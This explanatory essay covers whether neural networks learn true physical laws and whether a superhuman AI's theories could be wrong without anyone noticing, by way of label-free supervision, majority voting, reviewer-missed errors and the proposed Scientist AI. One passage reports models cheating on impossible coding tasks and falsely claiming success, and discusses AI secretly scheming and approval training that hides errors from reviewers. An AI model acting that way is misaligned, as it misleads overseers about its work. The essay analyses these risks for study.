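where *V* is the number of bins and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Halving the number of bins therefore removes about 60 percent of the shortfall.

Liu and colleagues also tried giving the network plain coordinates instead of tokens. Vafa and colleagues had found that coordinates worked less well, and Liu and colleagues initially got the same result. Small errors built up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the Sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding small random errors to the past positions during training, to make the network's predictions less sensitive to such errors. Plain coordinates then gave better predictions than tokens for every amount of data they tried.

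### Ellipses or forces

Even with a good map, the network did not learn Newton's description until Liu and colleagues limited how many past positions it could use. They used linear probes to search its internal numbers for the force on the planet and for measurements of the planet's elliptical orbit, such as length, width and direction.

| Past positions available | *R*² for the ellipse | *R*² for the force |
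|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

We can see why two positions favour force. If a planet kept moving in a straight line, its next step would be the same as its last one. Gravity adds a correction equal to the acceleration *a* times the square of the time step *Δt*:

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + *a*(*Δt*)²

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around the Sun at speed 1, with a time step of 0.2. One step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199), and now it is at (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Its acceleration is 1 towards the Sun, so the first coordinate must be reduced by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places. A network given only two positions needs something like this correction, whereas one given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue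 the curve.

The ellipse version predicted long paths better. Liu and colleagues explain that a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. The network that encoded the force most accurately was therefore worse at the task both were trained for, and anyone choosing between them by their predictions would have picked Kepler's description.

The result may depend on every star in this experiment having the same mass, which meant that a planet's position alone determined its acceleration. Vafa and colleagues varied the stars' masses in their solar systems, so a network would need at least three positions to determine how strongly a star pulls.

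Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with Newton's description would cope better with situations unlike its training data. Vafa and colleagues note that Lemos and colleagues had already recovered Newton's law of gravity from a network in 2023, using one with Newton's laws of motion built into its design.

### Did the test erase what it was looking for?

Fine-tuning changes a network, so it may destroy knowledge the network already had. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment and argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that this happened. They froze the trained network, fitted a linear probe for the force, and tested the probe on 50 sets of orbits unlike the training data. The probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with only 0.05 for the network's own estimates after full fine-tuning. A linear probe applied directly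 to the planets' coordinates reached 0.45, so the network had made the force much easier to read from its activations than from the coordinates.

Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the Sun. They argue that with so little variety, the network could reduce its error by discarding what it had encoded about speed and distance. This is a reasonable objection to the test on our own solar system, but it does not explain the formulas in the table, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those using solar systems drawn from the original range, with stars of half to five times the Sun's mass.

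The frozen network did not contain a clean version of Newton's law either. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave 1/*r*² plus an extra term involving the distance and the star's mass. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an *R*² of at most 0.83, well below what Liu and colleagues found with two past positions.

The two groups are partly answering different questions. A linear probe shows that researchers can extract the force from the network's internal numbers. Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that a probe may be able to read many things from a network, and that it doesn't show which of them the network uses. Their own test measures what the network does with a new task and a little data, and the network could contain the force and still fail to use it.

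Internò and colleagues found a similar problem with fine-tuning in simulations of gas and stars. They trained networks to predict how each simulation would develop, then probed them for the gas's internal energy. In a turbulent layer of gas, where the internal energy per unit of volume is 1.5 times the pressure, a formula fitted to the probe's output gave 1.48 times. This is a modest success, since pressure was one of the network's inputs. In a simulated supernova, the networks predicted badly, and the probe's errors averaged 140 percent. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18 percent. So fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have already contained information that it learned only during the test.

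### Is an ellipse a false theory?

The networks that encoded ellipses were right about the orbits. Vafa and colleagues calculated their orbits from Kepler's equation and left out the planets' pulls on one another, and Liu and colleagues simulated one planet at a time. Kepler's laws are exact under these conditions, so Newton's description could not predict a planet's position any better than Kepler's. Newton's would predict better if the planets disturbed one another, as Neptune disturbed Uranus. A network that encodes ellipses is a poor parallel to phlogiston, because it leaves out the cause of the motion rather than supplying a false one.

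The fine-tuned network's forces were false, but it is hard to find a theory behind them. Phlogiston chemists could say what they thought left a burning body, and Priestley could derive a new experiment from that idea. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that neural networks often capture real regularities, but in separate fragments that are each reliable in a limited range, rather than as a few principles that apply everywhere. He calls this *fractured understanding*, which describes the network better than "false theory" does. Ptolemy's astronomy was somewhat similar, since his model of the Moon predicted its direction well but its distance badly.

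Someone who only wants to know where a planet will be next week doesn't need a network that has learned the law of gravity. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* points out that the public pays for science mainly for its practical benefits and might be content with predictions alone. It uses the orbit experiment to argue against giving up on understanding so quickly. The experiment supports that argument when people want to apply a network to something it was not trained to predict, the way engineers apply Newton's law to plan a flight to the Moon.

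These were small networks trained on a single task, so we cannot infer from the results how the largest current systems represent physics. The results do show that what a network learns can depend heavily on choices that seem minor, such as the number of bins or the length of the memory. The accuracy of the predictions alone would not have revealed which description a network had learned. Vafa's and Liu's teams both had to decide in advance what to look for, which they could do because Newton had already found the law.

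## Could a superhuman AI's theory be wrong without anyone noticing?

The researchers who tested the orbit-predicting networks could recognise a wrong law of force because they already knew the right one. Nobody will have that advantage when an AI that builds theories better than any person works on questions people have not answered. Such an AI might produce a theory that, like phlogiston theory, predicts well and guides successful practice but is false.

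A superhuman AI's theory could certainly be wrong without anyone noticing. Lorentz's ether theory and Einstein's relativity make the same predictions, so no experiment can show which of them is false. But theories that people invent are equally open to this problem, so it gives no special reason to distrust an AI. How likely such an error is depends on how developers train the system and check its answers. Whether people could find it depends on what tests they can carry out and whether those tests require anyone to understand the theory.

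### Checking answers against one another

Developers often train an AI system by comparing its answers with correct ones, called *labels*. If nobody knows the correct answers, they can use *label-free supervision*, for instance by checking the answers against one another. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a simple version for yes-or-no questions:

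1. Write each question twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Give both versions to a language model and record its internal numbers for each.
3. Use a weighted sum to turn each set of numbers into a probability that the answer is true. Call these *p*⁺ for "yes" and *p*⁻ for "no".
4. Adjust the weights to make the following quantity, called the *loss*, as small as possible on average:

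(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + (the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. Answering 0.5 every time would also make it zero, so the second term penalises uncertain answers. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and 1 and 0 give zero.

Burns and colleagues argued that few features in a language model other than truth would behave this way. Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent when they asked the models directly. Showing one model a series of wrong answers first lowered its direct accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 percent but did not lower the method's accuracy.

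But nothing in the loss refers to truth. Swapping *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ for any question reverses the answer and leaves the loss unchanged. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can give the lowest possible loss. Let *h* be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and set *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The first term is then (*h* + 1 − *h* − 1)² = 0, and the second is zero because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0.

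For example, let *h* be 1, meaning yes, if the question has an even number of letters. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 and "Are cows birds?" has 12, so the answer to both is yes. These answers are perfectly consistent and completely confident.

The proof shows that such a set of answers exists, but not that training would find it. A weighted sum of a model's internal numbers may be unable to count letters, for example, and the result of training also depends on the method's inductive bias. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested the method on film reviews, which it was supposed to sort into positive and negative. They gave the reviews to a language model and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The method's accuracy fell to 50 percent, no better than chance, and in many runs it sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. When the prompt included the opinion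 of a character called Alice, the method tracked her opinion instead of the review.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding more consistency rules would solve this. A language model can represent what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs may be consistent. A phlogiston chemist would have agreed that metals lose phlogiston when they rust and rejected the statement that they don't, so his answers would pass the consistency test as easily as Lavoisier's.

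### Coherence with what a model has learned

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a richer kind of coherence. Their method looks for a set of labels that a language model can easily predict from one another. If *P* is the probability that the model gives to one label when it sees all the others, the method tries to maximise

*α* × (sum of log *P* over all the labels) − (number of contradictions)

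where *α* sets how much predictability counts. One of their examples has four statements. The first is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second is the reverse. The third is that cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the fourth is the reverse. If exactly one statement in each pair is true, there are four consistent ways to label them. But a model that has learned what "harmless" means will expect honesty and correct code to go together, so that labelling gets the highest score.

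The search starts by randomly labeling a few examples, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that best fits the others, and fixes contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and, especially early on, some that lower it, so that it can recover from a bad start.

Wen and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on correct ones.

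| Task | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with the method's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 80.5% | 79.7% |

People guessed the blog author's sex correctly only about 60 percent of the time, so the method revealed an ability that human labels would have hidden. The researchers also used it to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, its scores matched those of an assistant trained on human labels, though another AI model did the scoring. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

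The method did no better than chance at picking the better of two poems when the researchers secretly defined "better" as mentioning the sun. It can only find concepts that are *salient*, or prominent in what the model has already learned. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defends coherence on similar grounds. It argues that maximising coherence favours answers the model already finds likely, and that a model trained on a huge amount of text is the best available guide to what is likely.

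That is a good defence when the text contains the truth. But a model trained on every chemistry book of 1770 would very easily predict the phlogiston answers from one another. This kind of coherence can recover what people know, and perhaps some things they know without realising it. It is much weaker evidence for a theory that departs from everything people have written.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of label-free methods on less convenient data. When used to judge whether public statements were accurate, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Another test mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would be less confident about the opinions. No method reliably did well, and combining several helped only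 partly. The tests used language models from 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones.

### When wrong answers cancel out

Developers can also have a model answer each problem many times, then train it as if its most common answer were correct. This often works almost as well as training on correct answers, even though the most common answer is sometimes wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain why in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step adds together adjustments from many problems. If the wrong answers have nothing in common, their adjustments point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel.

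Suppose each problem pushes the model 0.1 units in the same useful direction. Three problems in ten have wrong labels, and each wrong label adds an unwanted push of 1 unit. The total of unrelated pushes grows only as the square root of their number, while pushes in the same direction add up in full.

| Problems | Useful push | Unwanted push if errors are unrelated | Unwanted push if errors are shared |
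|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5.5 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 55 | 3,000 |

Wilson and colleagues found that the majority's errors on maths problems were about as unrelated as random ones. Reversing up to 30 percent of correct labels at random left the direction of training intact, but reversing the same share by a rule that picked out the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones destroyed it. Even with unrelated errors, a model trained on correct answers still performed better.

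*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes how an error that shifts every answer the same way, such as a bias towards one value, gains strength from all the problems at once. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that training on self-generated rewards eventually collapses however carefully researchers tune it, although majority voting was among the slowest methods to degrade. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) puts it, consensus provides "no independent guarantee of correctness".

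A false theory can cause the same error in many predictions. A chemist who applies phlogiston theory to lead, tin and iron will expect all three to get lighter when they become calces, but all three get heavier. If a thousand copies of an AI system had learned such a theory, they would agree with one another, so a majority vote would not reveal the mistake.

### Which tests require people to understand the theory?

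People exposed the historical theories by comparing them with the world, and some of those comparisons would work on a theory that nobody understood.

| How people found the error | Example | Must anyone understand the theory? |
|---|---|---|
| A more precise measurement contradicted a prediction | Mars was 8 arcminutes from its predicted position | No |
| Something new became observable | The phases of Venus | No, if the AI system predicts what people will see |
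| Someone tried new conditions | Rumford's prolonged friction | Often, to know which conditions might matter |
| Someone separated two correlated causes | Snow's comparison of water companies | Usually, to know what to keep the same |
| Someone invented a rival theory | Clausius's repair of Carnot's argument | Usually, to know what to keep and what to change |

Carter points out in *The Legibility Problem* that grandmasters can trust chess programs even when they cannot explain the moves, because the programs win. He also notes that people have taken the diabetes drug metformin for over 70 years, although nobody fully understands how it works. A trial that compares patients who take a drug with patients who don't can show that the drug works without showing why, even if an AI system designed it.

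Rumford and Snow needed to know what the theories they tested claimed, because Rumford was trying to exhaust a supply of caloric and Snow was looking for people who breathed the same air. If an AI's theory of a disease used hundreds of unnamed quantities, an investigator in Snow's position would not know what to keep the same. She could assign people to groups at random, which would balance everything else on average, but only if she could control the suspected cause.

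The form of the AI's output therefore matters. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls a system an *oracle* if it predicts accurately without showing how its inputs lead to its predictions, and contrasts this with an AI system that writes down a mathematical theory. People could test the theory's assumptions one by one, even without knowing how the system arrived at it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is an oracle. *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (Thais, Trotta and colleagues, 2026) warns that accurate predictions from such a system do not guarantee that it has captured the underlying mechanism.

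### Slow, costly and missing tests

Even a simple test can take too long to run on every prediction an AI makes. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its AI had discovered 2.2 million new crystals. A laboratory that made and tested one crystal a day would need about 6,000 years to check them all. Thais and colleagues cite a critique by two materials scientists, who judged that the results did not meet basic standards of novelty and usefulness. The critics did not need to understand the AI system to reach that judgment.

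Other tests take a very long time. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains AI systems on tasks where a program can check the answer. The essay *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* argues that this suits coding much better than science, because scientists may need centuries to find out which theory is right. Astronomers, for example, looked for stellar parallax from antiquity until 1838. The essay goes too far in calling Copernicus's system less accurate than Ptolemy's, but equal accuracy is enough for its argument. A system rewarded only for accurate predictions in 1543 would have had little reason to prefer the Sun-centred theory.

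Some questions can't be tested safely. For example, people want to know whether a very capable AI system is dangerous before they release it, but the most direct test is to release it and see what happens.

### Errors that reviewers miss

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, responds to a plan to have AI systems do much of the research on making later systems safe. It argues that undetected errors are a particular danger in this research, which would have to estimate how likely the next system is to be *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The paper argues that this estimate could be convincing and badly wrong even if the AI systems doing the research were not trying to deceive anyone.

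Some of this research consists of judgements that have no clear standard of success and that people get wrong in systematic ways, such as how much people can learn about a strong model from an experiment on a weak one. Training an AI system on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Suppose the system starts out making 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would notice 80. If training removes nine tenths of those 80, 28 mistakes remain, including the 20 that reviewers miss. The work is more accurate, but reviewers now find 8 mistakes instead of 80, so they will overestimate the improvement.

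Training could also add hidden mistakes if it rewards work for sounding convincing. AI systems may also make mistakes so unlike human ones that reviewers don't think to look for them. For instance, an AI doing research might choose a file name that reveals a test's purpose to the system being tested.

AI systems often share training data, methods and parameters, so their errors may be correlated. Suppose ten studies each have a 1 in 10 chance of wrongly finding a dangerous system safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 1 in 10 billion. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption that has a 1 in 20 chance of being false and would mislead every study if it were false. The chance that all ten are wrong is then at least 1 in 20, and adding studies that rely on the same assumption would not bring it below that.

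In physics, later experiments usually expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues cite the ether as an example. Fresnel had used the ether to derive a correct formula for light in moving water, so they are wrong to describe it as widely accepted despite a lack of supporting evidence. The real history supports their point better, since a false theory with good evidence is harder to doubt. They add that in AI safety, the correction might come only after developers have released a dangerous system.

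Their paper is an argument and does not measure how often such errors occur. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time when a coding task was impossible, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples. But they accept that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. The argument applies much better to some subjects than to others. If an AI system had a false theory of superconductors, engineers would probably notice when a wire failed to work. An undetected error is more likely where AI systems make the same mistakes and nobody can run a decisive test.

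### How AI could make errors easier to find

An AI system could also expose errors that people would miss. Stanford worried that scientists accept a theory because they have not thought of its best rival. An AI system could propose thousands of rivals and work out where their predictions differ. When Priestley heated lead calx in hydrogen, for example, phlogiston theory and oxygen theory both allowed the calx to turn into lead, but they differed on whether the lead should weigh more or less than the calx. A system that compared the theories could have recommended weighing the lead, and Priestley could have done so without knowing where the recommendation came from.

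Rival theories proposed by copies of one system might all share its blind spots. *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* suggests using many AI scientists with different biases, each stubbornly pursuing its own research programme. Prout's idea about atomic weights took a century to recover from the evidence against it. Few people can spend a career on such an idea, but AI systems might be able to pursue hundreds at once.

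In mathematics, people can already confirm results they do not understand. If an AI system writes a proof in a formal language, a program called a *proof checker* can confirm that every step follows from earlier ones, however long or strange the proof is. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. The program does not test whether the premises are true. It would have accepted a formal version of Carnot's argument, which validly derives a true conclusion from the false premise that an engine uses up no heat. But a formal proof lists every premise, so physicists would have known which ones to test.

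In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would give probabilities for statements and so would not have to commit to one theory. Its developers would train it to approximate the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability a statement should have given the evidence. The search for Vulcan shows how this could help. Suppose an astronomer in 1859 starts with the made-up probabilities below, then carries out a search that has an 80 percent chance of finding the planet if it exists, and finds nothing. We multiply the planet's probability by 0.2, the chance of finding nothing if it exists, leave the others unchanged, and then rescale them all to add up to 100 percent.

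| Explanation of Mercury's orbit | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| A planet | 40% | 12% |
| Many small bodies | 30% | 44% |
| A different law of gravity | 10% | 15% |
| Something else | 20% | 29% |

The probability that Newton's law is wrong has risen by half, although nobody has proposed a better law. The design also addresses the worry about convincing mistakes, because the developers would not train the system on how its answers affect people.

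Scientist AI is still a proposal, supported by what Bengio and colleagues call "semi-formal arguments". Its training is supposed to remove inconsistencies, but as the letter-counting example shows, consistent probabilities can be completely wrong unless evidence constrains them too. The system's conclusions also depend on the probabilities it starts with. If the astronomer had given "something else" 1 percent instead of 20, he would have been overconfident from the start. And if two theories predict exactly the same observations, every result multiplies their probabilities by the same amount, so the ratio between them never changes.
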